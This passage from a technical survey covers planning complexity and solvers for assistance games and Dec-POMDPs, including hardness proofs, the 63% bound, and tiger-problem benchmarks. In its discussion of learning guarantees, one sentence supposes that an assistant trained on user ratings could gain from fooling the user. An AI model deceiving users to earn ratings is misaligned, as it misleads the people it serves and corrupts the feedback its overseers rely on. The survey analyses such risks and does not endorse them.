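If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agents can agree on it in advance and always pass. Otherwise, agent 2's answers define an assignment that violates at least a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses. When the environment draws a violated clause, agent 1 can make it true only by giving at least one variable a different value than agent 2 would, and agent 2 is asked about that variable with probability at least 1/3. If agent 1 misreports the clause instead, the spot check detects this with probability at least one over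 the number of steps. The team therefore fails a round with probability at least one over some polynomial.

Repetition turns this small chance of failure into a large one. The team plays many rounds, each with a new random clause, and earns a reward of 1 only if it passes them all. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help the agents, because each new clause is independent of what they remember. If they fail each round with a probability of at least 1/10,000, they pass all of 50,000 rounds with a probability of at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

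The best expected reward is therefore either 1 or less than 0.01, and adding rounds can make the ratio between the two cases as large as we like. Estimating the best expected reward of a Dec-POMDP to within any fixed factor is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every instance. The same is true of partially observable assistance games, because any two-agent Dec-POMDP is such a game with one possible goal.

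An assistant might compute each action when it needs it, without estimating values or writing out policy tables. Suppose two fast programs of this kind always earned at least 10% of the best reward. Running them on the clause game a few hundred times would show whether they passed about one time in ten or almost never. This test would solve every NEXP problem in randomised polynomial time. Theorists consider that very unlikely to be possible but have not ruled it out, so the result for policies, unlike the result for values, depends on a conjecture.

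Restricting the team to a single decision lowers the complexity class but does not make approximation easy. *Entangled games are hard to approximate* (2007) restates a consequence of the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that can be checked by reading only a few symbols. In a one-round game with two provers and a constant number of possible answers, it is NP-hard to approximate the best success probability to within some constant. If the game's description lists all possible questions, this is the one-step team problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.

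### A single agent that cannot see the state

Approximation remains hard even when one agent receives all the observations, as in a POMDP. Lusena and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value of every POMDP to within a fixed factor only if P = PSPACE. Their proof uses interactive proofs with a single prover. An agent sets some of a formula's variables and chance sets the others. The formula is built so that the agent's best strategy makes it true either almost always or almost never.

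Simpler policies are also hard to approximate. Consider an agent that observes nothing, so that its policy is just a list of actions. The environment secretly draws one of a formula's $m$ clauses, and the agent sets the variables one after another. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent fails with a probability of at least $1/m$. Lusena and colleagues chain $m^2$ copies of this game together and pay a reward of 1 only if the agent passes them all. Its chance of success is then at most

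$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \le e^{-m}.$$

With ten clauses, that is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, compared with 1 if the formula can be satisfied. A fast algorithm guaranteed to come within any fixed factor of optimal would therefore imply P = NP.

The same holds for policies that react only to the latest observation. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a policy at least as good as the average of all such policies.

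They also point out that existing algorithms may be fast and close to optimal on many instances, since the theorems only rule out a guarantee that covers every instance. Such a guarantee is possible for some restricted kinds of problem. In 1996, Dima Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko studied POMDPs in which the reward is the probability of reaching a goal and only a limited number of states produce the same observation. For any fixed limit, a fast algorithm can find a policy within a constant error of the best.

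### The best guarantee for one round of assistance

In an assistance game where only θ is hidden, the human knows everything and wants the assistant to succeed. This allows a guarantee that is impossible for general POMDPs, at least when each goal lasts for a single round.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of $T$ rounds with a new goal in each. The human sees the goal $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the goal and on both actions. With $N$ goals, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, the number of policy pairs is

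$$M_H^{N} \cdot M_A^{M_H}.$$

Ten goals and five actions a side give $5^{10} \cdot 5^5 = 5^{15}$ pairs, about $3 \times 10^{10}$.

This instance is easy to solve given the rewards and how often each goal occurs. A planner can try each assistant policy in turn and find the human's best action for each goal separately, as in the modified Bellman update. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ assistant policies, and each takes $10 \times 5 = 50$ lookups, so the whole search takes 156,250 lookups. But if the human and the assistant each have 20 actions, there are $20^{20}$ assistant policies, or about $10^{26}$.

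To handle larger games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe an assistant policy as a set $S$. Each member $x$ of the set pairs a human action with the assistant's response to it, and every human action has one response. Since the human picks the best pair for her goal, the set is worth

$$f_\theta(S) = \max \{\, r(x; \theta) : x \in S \,\}.$$

Adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to one of its subsets, because the larger set may already contain something better. Functions with this property of diminishing returns are called submodular. The rule of one response per human action is called a partition matroid constraint. For submodular functions under this constraint, known polynomial-time algorithms reach a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum.

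The loss comes from rounding fractions to whole responses. The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the assistant may mix fractions of several responses to each human action. It then draws one response per human action, using the fractions as probabilities. Suppose that for some goal, each of five human actions has one good response with a fraction of 1/5. The easier problem treats this goal as fully served because the fractions add up to 1. But if the algorithm draws the responses independently, the probability of drawing at least one good response is only $1 - (4/5)^5$, or about 67%. With more human actions and proportionally smaller fractions, this probability falls towards 63%.

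No fast algorithm can guarantee more than a $1 - 1/e$ fraction of the optimal reward unless P = NP. In the hard instances, the human knows exactly what she wants and cooperates fully, but has too few signals to tell the assistant. Her actions are only signals and don't affect the reward, and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some of the goals. Suppose there are two signals and six equally likely goals. Response A satisfies goals 1 to 3, B satisfies 4 to 6, and C satisfies 2 to 5. Using A and B, the team can satisfy every goal. A planner that starts with the single most useful response picks C, and can then add only one more goal. With more signals and responses, this is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating $1 - 1/e$ on it is NP-hard.

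### Learning to reach 63%

The two players may not know in advance which goals will come up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare what the players earn with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Write $G_T$ for the players' total reward over $T$ rounds and $G_T^*$ for the total that the best fixed pair would have earned. For a target fraction $\alpha$, the assistance regret is

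$$\alpha\, G_T^* - G_T .$$

If this grows more slowly than $T$, the shortfall per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, if the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the players' long-run average is at least about 0.57.

In the first of two schemes, the human runs an algorithm that computes a policy pair from all past goals, and plays her half of it. The assistant never sees the half computed for it and instead learns by trial and error, with a separate learner for each human action. Whenever the human switches policy, the assistant has to relearn, so the scheme works best if she switches rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The regret bound over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds.

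The second scheme lowers the growth to $\sqrt{T}$, again up to logarithms, so four times as many rounds are enough. Before play begins, the two players must agree on a random string of actions and a code for assistant policies. To switch the assistant's policy, the human plays the string and then spells out the new policy in the code. With five actions a side and a million rounds, the string takes 18 actions and the policy another five. The chance that she ever plays the string by accident is at most one in a million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no scheme can improve on $\sqrt{T}$, but they leave open whether one can reach it without prior agreement.

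The bounds are still far from practical. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for five actions per side falls below 0.1 per round after about four billion rounds in the first scheme and 250,000 in the second. Learning could be faster in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

Two assumptions limit how far the guarantee applies to a real assistant. It assumes that the human follows her half of the scheme, which includes running an optimisation algorithm over policy pairs, and that the assistant observes the reward after every round. A developer would have to supply that reward signal, and if it came from user ratings, the assistant could again gain from fooling the user.

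The 63% limit applies to learning too. Unless RP = NP, no learning algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can guarantee a factor above 63% with regret bounded by a polynomial in the size of the game times $T^{1-c}$, for some constant $c > 0$. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may miss some yes-answers but never gives a false yes. The proof gives the learner random goals from a coverage problem. If some choice of responses satisfies every goal, a learner that beat 63% would probably produce a policy pair that performs better than any pair could if no such choice existed.

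All of this assumes that the sequence of goals is fixed before play starts. If the goals can react to past play, learning can fail. For example, with five signals, six goals and one correct response for each goal, some fixed pair of policies always handles at least 5/6 of the rounds in hindsight, because it can ignore the rarest goal. But the players choose independently in each round, so there is always a goal that they get right with a probability of at most 1/2. An opponent who keeps choosing that goal limits their expected success rate to at most 1/2. This is below even the weaker target, which is at least 63% of 5/6, or about 0.53, so the regret grows in proportion to $T$. A user who keeps returning with whatever the assistant handled badly would have a similar effect, though probably a milder one.

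Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open two extensions, to long interactions with a fixed goal and to assistants with private information. The limit also applies to long interactions, because a two-step game in which the human moves first already contains the one-round problem. No one knows whether a fast planner can guarantee 63%, or any fixed fraction, of the optimum over a long interaction.

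### Guarantees from informative observations

The hard POMDPs hide something important for many steps. In 2022, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showed that planning becomes much easier if every observation reveals something about the state. Write $O(b)$ for the distribution of observations when the agent's belief is $b$. Their condition is that for some $\gamma > 0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

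$$\lVert O(b) - O(b') \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 .$$

If an oven is either hot or cold and a thermometer reports the correct state 85% of the time, $\gamma$ is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$. If the thermometer is broken and shows each reading half the time regardless of the oven's state, $\gamma$ is 0.

Under this condition, observations matter less as they age. Two agents that start with different beliefs but see the same observations come to agree, so a planner can use a policy that depends only on a window of recent actions and observations. The window's length grows with the logarithm of $|S|h/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and with a power of $1/\gamma$. With two actions and two observations, a ten-step window has $4^{10}$ possible contents, about a million, however long the agent acts. The planning time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like $n^{\log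 n}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about $10^{30}$, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest unless the window is short.

Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better, but they assumed the exponential time hypothesis.

Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang extended the approach to several agents in 2023, using the coordinator who sees only common information. They assume that observations are informative and that agents share information regularly, for instance with a one-step delay, and they justify both assumptions with hardness results. The planner then needs to store only a recent window of the common information. It finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, meaning a set of policies where no agent can gain much by changing only its own.

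An equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. In the two-step kitchen, suppose the human always starts with bread and then adds what her meal still needs, while the robot always prepares meat and then tomatoes. Every sandwich fails, and the value is 1/2. Neither cook can raise it by changing only their own policy, although the best joint policy achieves 1. Liu and Zhang's later work also covers the team optimum, but only under further assumptions about the problem's structure.

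A hidden goal fits these conditions badly. If the user would do the same thing under two different goals, her action doesn't distinguish them, and $\gamma$ is 0. The goal also stays the same, so old evidence about it stays relevant. A coding assistant that looked only at a recent window could lose an instruction its user gave once, at the start.

Other guarantees apply when agents affect only those near them and can see who is nearby, as in tasks such as formation control and obstacle avoidance. DeWeese and Qu's earlier work on this model provides three explicit policies that are tractable to compute, and their 2025 paper, *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, develops a framework for near-optimal policies. The model fits a fleet of robots better than an assistant that edits the same files as its user and cannot see her goal.

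The table compares what these results allow a fast algorithm to guarantee on every instance of a problem.

| Problem | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP or partially observable assistance game | No fixed fraction of the best reward | Proved outright for estimating the value; for policies, it assumes that randomised polynomial time does not cover NEXP |
| One-step team problem with listed observations | Some fraction below 1 is out of reach | P ≠ NP |
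| POMDP | No fixed fraction of the best value | P ≠ PSPACE |
| One-round assistance game with known rewards and goal frequencies | 63% of the best reward | P ≠ NP for the claim that no more is possible |
| The same game, repeated and learned | 63% of what the best fixed pair would earn, in the long run | Goals do not react to play, the human follows the scheme, and the assistant sees the rewards |
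| POMDP with informative observations | Any chosen error, in quasi-polynomial time | Every observation helps to distinguish any two beliefs |
| Team with informative observations and regular sharing | An approximate equilibrium, in quasi-polynomial time | The team optimum needs further structure |
| Agents that interact only with visible neighbours | Near-optimal policies that are tractable in some cases | Both influence and visibility are local |

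## Choosing a solver when both sides have private observations

No fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best reward on every Dec-POMDP, but a developer only has to solve one. Researchers have built several kinds of solver, and many have reported results on the same small puzzle, which Ranjit Nair and colleagues published in 2003.

Two agents face two doors. A tiger is behind one and treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At each step, each agent either listens or opens one of the doors. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and neither can tell the other what it heard. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and both agents hear only noise, so an agent that was listening can't tell that anything has changed.

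| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Over four steps, an agent has 15 possible observation histories and three actions for each, so it has $3^{15} = 14{,}348{,}907$ policies. The pair has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ joint policies, and a computer evaluating a billion per second would finish in 2.4 days. With six steps, the pair has about $10^{60}$ joint policies.

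In the best three-step plan, both agents listen twice. At the third step, an agent that heard the tiger on the same side both times opens the other door, and otherwise it listens again. Each agent therefore opens the treasure's door with probability 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225 and listens with probability 0.255. The expected reward for the third step is 9.19, and the first two steps give a total reward of −4, so the plan is worth 5.19.

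### Building plans from the last step backwards

An agent's policy can be drawn as a tree, with an action at the root and one branch for each observation. Dynamic programming starts with the trees for the last step, which in the tiger problem are the three single actions. An operation called a backup then builds every tree that is one step longer by choosing a first action and attaching an existing tree to each observation. The number of trees per agent grows from 3 to 27, then 2,187, then 14,348,907.

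In 2004, Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein added pruning. Their algorithm discards a tree if the agent has an equally good alternative for every belief about the state and the partner's remaining trees. Each discarded tree leaves the partner with less to consider, so the algorithm alternates between the agents until it can discard no more. The result is still optimal, but pruning often removes too few trees. In the tiger problem, for example, the algorithm keeps all three one-step trees because each is the best choice under some belief.

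Many of those beliefs never arise in practice, but a planner that works backwards can't identify them until it reaches the first step. Memory-bounded dynamic programming, which dates from 2007, guesses in advance which beliefs will arise and keeps only a fixed number of trees. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) describes the method and a refinement of it.

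Suppose the planner keeps three trees per agent and is solving the three-step tiger problem. It has already built the 27 two-step trees for each agent. One step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. A quick heuristic supplies a belief that might hold after the first action, say an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left.
2. The planner evaluates all $27 \times 27 = 729$ pairs of trees at that belief. In the best pair, both agents listen, then open the right door if they hear the tiger on the left and listen again if they don't. This is worth 7.95, compared with 7.50 for opening the right door at once and then listening.
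3. The planner stores this pair and repeats the search for two more beliefs. At 50% it stores the tree that listens twice, and at 15% the mirror image of the first tree.
4. It discards the other 24 trees of each agent and backs up the three it kept. This gives 27 three-step trees, where the exact method without pruning would have 2,187.

The best pair of these three-step trees is the optimal plan, worth 5.19. With a longer horizon, the planner does the same amount of work for each extra step. In 2007 this method could handle the tiger problem with a horizon of 100,000.

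But the outcome depends heavily on which beliefs the heuristic supplies. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once is 85% sure of it. If the two agents could pool two matching sounds, they would be 97% sure. Suppose the heuristic supplies beliefs of 97%, 50% and 3% instead. The planner then keeps trees in which the agent opens the same door whatever it hears next, and the best plan it can build from them is to listen three times, for a value of −6.

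Seuken and Zilberstein prove an error bound, but for a different shortcut. Their refinement considers only the likeliest observations in each backup. With two actions, five observations and five stored trees, a full backup produces 39,062,500 pairs of trees, while a backup with two observations produces 2,500. If the observations it considers always have a total probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the shortcut costs at most

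$$T^2 (1 - \varepsilon)(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

over $T$ steps. In the tiger example the planner considers both observations, so this bound is zero, yet the poor choice of beliefs still loses 11 points.

### Searching from the first step forwards

Other exact solvers build policies from the first action onward. *MAA\** (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005) introduced multi-agent A\*, which searches through partial joint policies that specify only the early steps. For each one, it calculates an upper bound on the value of any completion, for instance by assuming that the agents can share everything from then on. The search always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. When the policy with the highest bound is complete, it is optimal, because no other policy can have a higher value.

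In the three-step tiger problem, if both agents begin by opening the left door, they lose an average of 15 on that step. Even if they then shared all their observations, they could gain only 10.8 in the remaining two steps. The bound is therefore −4.2, which is below 5.19, so the search never examines the 531,441 joint policies that begin this way. Bounds can also be much too high. If both agents begin by listening twice, the same method gives a bound of 13.0, and a search with bounds this loose has to examine many poor policies.

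Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues reduced the work in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) by merging observation histories that provably call for the same action. An agent that has heard "left, right" has the same information as one that has heard "right, left", so four histories become three. Clustering made the five-step tiger problem solvable in 2009, and generating branches only when the search requires them extended this to six steps in 2011.

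In 2023, Koops, Jansen and colleagues doubled the record to 12 steps, solved in 762 seconds, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs*. Earlier versions of the algorithm chose all the actions for a time step at once, which at the third step of the tiger problem means $3^8 = 6{,}561$ alternatives. The new version chooses an action for one history of one agent at a time, so it never has more than three alternatives. Its upper bounds are also tighter, because they let the agents share their early observations once and then treat the rest as a smaller Dec-POMDP. The solver can stop that smaller calculation early and still have a valid bound.

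In March 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still called this solver the state of the art for exact planning. On a task in which two robots push boxes, it solved the four-step version in 18 seconds but ran out of memory on the five-step version, with a limit of 16 GB.

Integer programming is another way to find an exact solution. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2018; first appeared in 2007) describes a policy by its sequences of actions and observations. In the four-step tiger problem, each agent has $3 + 18 + 108 + 648 = 777$ possible sequences, and a policy is 15 of them that fit together as a tree. The planner therefore needs 777 yes-or-no variables per agent, whereas a list of whole policies would have 14 million entries.

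A standard optimisation program can then find the best selection. It took 72 seconds to solve this problem for four steps, while other exact solvers took hours. But the reward depends on pairs of sequences, and with four steps there are $648^2 = 419{,}904$ full-length pairs. Each extra step multiplies that number by 36, so memory soon runs out.

### Planning over occupancy states

A central planner that has chosen both agents' rules can calculate how likely they are to make each possible observation. An occupancy state lists the probability of every combination of a world state and the two agents' histories. After both agents have listened once, it has eight entries, including the probability that the tiger is on the left and both heard it there, which is $0.5 \times 0.85^2 \approx 0.36$.

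Given an occupancy state and a rule for each agent's next action, the planner can compute the next occupancy state exactly. The team problem is therefore a deterministic MDP whose states are occupancy states. This is the coordinator's view from the assistance games above, applied to a team with no common information. The optimal value is piecewise linear and convex in the occupancy state, so the planner can apply what it learns at one occupancy state to others nearby.

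In 2016, Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues used this idea in FB-HSVI, a solver that can come within a chosen error of the optimum if it runs to completion. It groups similar histories to save memory. Choosing both agents' rules together still took a lot of computation, because the number of pairs of rules is doubly exponential.

In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), Peralez, Delage and colleagues let the planner choose one agent's rule and then the other's, although the agents still act at the same time. Each update then takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but that size can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their solver approaches the optimum in the long run but gives no guarantee when stopped. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), which covers games between two opponents, still identifies the planner's very large decision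 space as the computational difficulty.

### Learning and local improvement

Multi-agent reinforcement learning can use a simulator instead of a complete table of probabilities, so it is usable when there are too many states to list. In one common design for centralised training and decentralised execution, the developer trains a "critic" that sees the true state and both agents' histories and estimates how good the agents' actions were. Each agent adjusts its policy using those estimates, but the policy takes only the agent's own history as input. The developer discards the critic after training.

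QMIX, a method from 2018, instead gives each agent its own estimate of how good each action is. Another network combines these into an estimate for the team, with the restriction that raising one agent's estimate can never lower the team's. Each agent can then pick its own best action. This restriction prevents QMIX from representing some problems exactly, including the tiger problem. There, opening the tiger's door is an agent's worst choice unless its partner opens it too, in which case it is the best (−50, compared with −100 or −101 for the other two actions).

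Neither design has a general guarantee of how close the learned policy is to the optimum. Learning without central training can fail badly even on small problems. Peralez and colleagues tested two algorithms in which each agent learns separately. Over 100 steps of the tiger problem, these scored −184.71 and −165.42, little better than the −200 the agents would get by listening at every step. Planning over occupancy states scored 170.91. This comparison doesn't measure how well a centrally trained learner would have done.

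*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a full model but gives each agent only a few memory states. It improves one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed, then switches. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory, but it may find only a local optimum, where neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

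The problem appears in a game where two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if their choices differ. If each starts out choosing A 90% of the time, the other's best response is A, so the pair settles on A and earns 2 instead of 6. The algorithm therefore gives extra weight to high rewards at first, which leads this pair to B, and gradually returns to the ordinary average. It also changes policies in small steps so that the agents don't rule out useful behaviour too early.

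### How close the best policies are to optimal

Over 20 steps of the tiger problem, FB-HSVI scored 28.75. Two solvers from 2024 raised this to 29.12 and 30.37, and Sinha and colleagues reached 31.58 in April 2026 with three memory states per agent. Nobody could have told from the earlier scores alone how much room for improvement was left.

Repeating short plans can earn more over 20 steps than any plan the four solvers found. Suppose the agents follow the best three-step plan and then start again, ignoring everything they have heard. The plan treats left and right alike, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door when they restart, and each repetition earns another 5.19 on average. Five repetitions followed by the best five-step plan, which is worth 7.03, give a total of 32.98.

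| Steps | Best value reported by these solvers | Short optimal plans in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.38 (optimal, 2011) | 10.38 |
| 10 | 15.18 (optimal, 2023) | 15.18 |
| 12 | 20.76 (optimal, 2023) | 20.76 |
| 20 | 31.58 (2026) | 32.98 |
| 50 | 81.03 (2024) | 84.89 |
| 100 | 170.91 (2024) | 170.91 |

So the long horizons in this benchmark are less impressive than they look. The 100-step tiger problem has an enormous number of joint policies, but the best score in the table equals the combined score of 32 three-step plans and one four-step plan.

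Oliehoek and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that comparing approximate solvers with each other cannot reveal whether they all fall short of the optimum. Measuring how far short they could fall requires an upper bound on the optimal value. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) computes one for long horizons by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. For 100 steps of the tiger problem, the bound is 206.4, so a policy with value 170.91 achieves at least 82% of the optimum and might be optimal.

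The same method gives much stronger assurance for the box-pushing robots. Over 100 steps, the best policy Koops and colleagues found scores 2,433.5 and their upper bound is 2,453.4, so the policy achieves at least 99% of the optimal score. In a task with two Mars rovers, Sinha and colleagues' best policy scores 253.93 against a 2024 upper bound of 265.7, so it achieves at least 95% of the optimal score.

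These are good results, since brute force is infeasible on these problems. Even four steps of box pushing allow about $7 \times 10^{187}$ joint policies, and the 2023 solver found an optimal one in about ten seconds. But the benchmarks have few states, with 2 in the tiger problem, 100 in box pushing and 432 in a firefighting task. Many also have structure that makes them easy to solve. In a problem with two recycling robots, the joint histories always merge into at most four groups, which is why Koops and colleagues could solve 1,500 steps exactly in 113 seconds.

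Sinha and colleagues found that rovers with no memory score 252.63, almost as much as their best policy. They conclude that some of the largest benchmarks are easier than the tiger problem and call for new ones that require memory. Other solvers are designed for problems with a particular structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), for example, adapts a best-response method to large problems where actions have deterministic outcomes.

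A developer with a small model and few steps can use heuristic search to get a provably optimal policy. For longer horizons, it makes sense to run an approximate solver alongside one that computes upper bounds, and to check whether running short optimal plans one after another does better. None of the exact methods here can handle a coding assistant that has read 30 files, unless its developer can drastically compress the state and the histories. The developer would probably have to rely on learning, and could solve a miniature version of the task exactly to measure how much reward the learned policy loses on it. Good performance on the miniature would be encouraging, but it wouldn't bound the loss on the full task.

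### A policy for every agent

All of these solvers choose a policy for every member of the team and assume that each member will follow it. Memory-bounded dynamic programming stores policy trees in pairs, occupancy states depend on both agents' rules, and centralised training adjusts all the policies together. The assumption is reasonable for two robots from the same factory, but not for an assistant working with a human, because a developer can't assign a policy to the human.

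Suppose a human and an assistant face the tiger problem for three steps. The assistant follows its half of the optimal plan, but the human listens once, opens the door opposite the sound, and then listens again. Her early guess gives an average reward of −7.5. It also moves the tiger without the assistant noticing, so half the time the assistant hears two matching sounds and opens a door that is no better than a random choice. The pair's expected reward falls from 5.19 to −33.5. If the assistant knew about her habit, it would do best to listen at every step, which would raise the expected reward to −11.5.

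## Planning against a fixed model of the human

Most research on assistance has the assistant plan around the human's likely behaviour, as in the tiger problem with a human who opens a door too early. The developer writes down or learns a rule that predicts what the human will do, keeps this human model fixed, and computes the assistant's best response to it. Planning then takes much less computation, but the assistant can only adapt to the predicted behaviour, even if the human and assistant could do far better by both changing what they do.

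### The assistance POMDP

The simplest human model is a function $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that the human takes action $a^H$ in state $s$ when her goal is $\theta$. With this function fixed, she is part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best response is then equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, its actions are the assistant's, and its transition probabilities average over what the human might do:

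$$P(s', \theta \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

The assistant updates its belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule as before, with $\pi_H$ supplying the probability of each human action under each goal.

How much easier planning becomes depends on the game. In the one-round game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, no fast algorithm that plans for both players can guarantee more than 63% of the best reward unless P = NP. Against a fixed human, the same game is trivial because the assistant can choose its response to each of her actions separately. With 20 actions per player, it compares 400 average rewards, while a planner for both players has to choose among $10^{26}$ assistant policies.

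In a long interaction where only $\theta$ is hidden, the problem is in PSPACE even without a fixed model of the human, and it remains PSPACE-complete with one because Fern and colleagues' hardness proof uses a fixed human. Fixing the model lets the planner avoid searching through the human's possible rules, but the modified Bellman update also avoids that search without fixing her behaviour. Fixing the model lowers the complexity class most when both sides have private observations of the world. Planning for both players is then NEXP-complete, while computing the best response to a simple human model is in PSPACE.

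That saving shrinks if the human model has a long memory. The assistant has to reason about what she remembers, so a model with $m$ memory states increases the number of POMDP states from $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ to $|S| \cdot |\Theta| \cdot m$. A human who remembers 20 binary observations has $2^{20}$ possible memories, about a million. The problem stays in PSPACE if a short program can compute her next action from her history, but a solver that lists every state will soon run out of memory. The recurrent neural networks that Laidlaw and colleagues use as human models carry more than 100,000 numbers from one step to the next, so no solver could list their states, but a computer can still sample actions from them.

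Fern and colleagues also found a case in which the assistant barely needs to plan. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant tries one helper action, such as offering a shortcut to a folder. If it matches what she wants to do, the team earns a bonus of 1, and otherwise she carries on without penalty. An assistant that always offers the most likely match misses, on average, at most as many bonuses as the entropy of the goal distribution in bits, compared with an assistant that knows her goal. For 1,024 equally likely folders, that is at most ten bonuses, however long she works.

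The bound is easy to see if her goal fully determines her actions. When her most likely action has probability $p$, the assistant loses $1 - p$ on average. Her action reveals on average at least $-\log_2 p$ bits about her goal, and $-\log_2 p$ is never less than $1 - p$. Since ten bits identify one folder among 1,024, the losses cannot add up to more than ten on average. The argument fails when a wrong guess does damage, which is the case for most assistants that act on the user's work.

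### Where best responses get stuck

Suppose a human and an assistant each choose A or B, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Assistant chooses A | Assistant chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Human chooses B | 0 | 1 |

If the human has always chosen B, perhaps because an older assistant did, alternating best responses keep both players at B. This is a local optimum like the one in the game with rewards of 2 and 6. Alternating never lowers the reward, because each player can keep its old policy, but here the reward stays at 1 when 10 is available. Collecting new data doesn't help, because the human in the data still chooses B. The players would be stuck even if both choosing B earned 0.01 instead of 1, so alternating best responses guarantee no fixed fraction of the optimal reward.

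Some randomness in the human model can move the pair from B to A. If the model predicts A with probability $p$, the assistant expects $10p$ from A and $1 - p$ from B, so it switches to A once $p$ exceeds 1/11. When the assistant chooses B, a noisily rational human with $\beta = 1$ still chooses A about 27% of the time, so the assistant switches to A, she follows, and they get the reward of 10. With $\beta = 5$ she chooses A only 0.7% of the time, so both stay at B.

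Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it is a best response to an expert who acts as though no robot existed. In a navigation example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two places have high reward. The robot learned little from the expert's route beyond the location of the highest reward, but it learned both locations from a route planned to be informative.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how much a robot can learn from such an expert. In their example, a human and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other. To build an L, the human can add the next block on top or at the side, and both are equally good. To build the other shape, she has to add it at the side. A robot that expects a perfect solo builder and starts with a probability of $b$ for the other shape will,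 on seeing a block at the side, raise it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

If $b = 0.3$, this is only 0.46, so the robot still chooses the L and puts the last block on top. If she had put a block on top, that would also have pointed to the L. She therefore has no move that gets her the other shape, and assuming she is more rational cannot raise the 0.46.

Two more rounds of reasoning remove the problem. A human who wants the L and knows how this robot learns should place her block on top, because that makes her goal clear, while a block at the side might mislead the robot. A robot that expects this can read a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal for games in which one human action is enough to tell the goals apart. In these games, the robot can plan as if it will know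 the goal from the next step on, so it only has to solve an ordinary MDP for each goal. For other games, that assumption is too optimistic and the proof does not apply.

### Predicting what people do

A developer can get a human model in several ways. A noisily rational model needs only the reward function and no data about people. Imitation learning trains a network to predict recorded human actions, without assuming how rational people are. A third kind of model combines imitation with planning. Fern and colleagues use a less demanding mixture for users they know little about, starting with a prior that favours nearly optimal behaviour and updating it by Bayes' rule as the user acts.

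Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models in their Minecraft game. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each player can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but few are valid at any moment. The goal $\theta$ is a house, which the human sees as a transparent blueprint and the assistant does not see. The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks left to place or break, so a correct change earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

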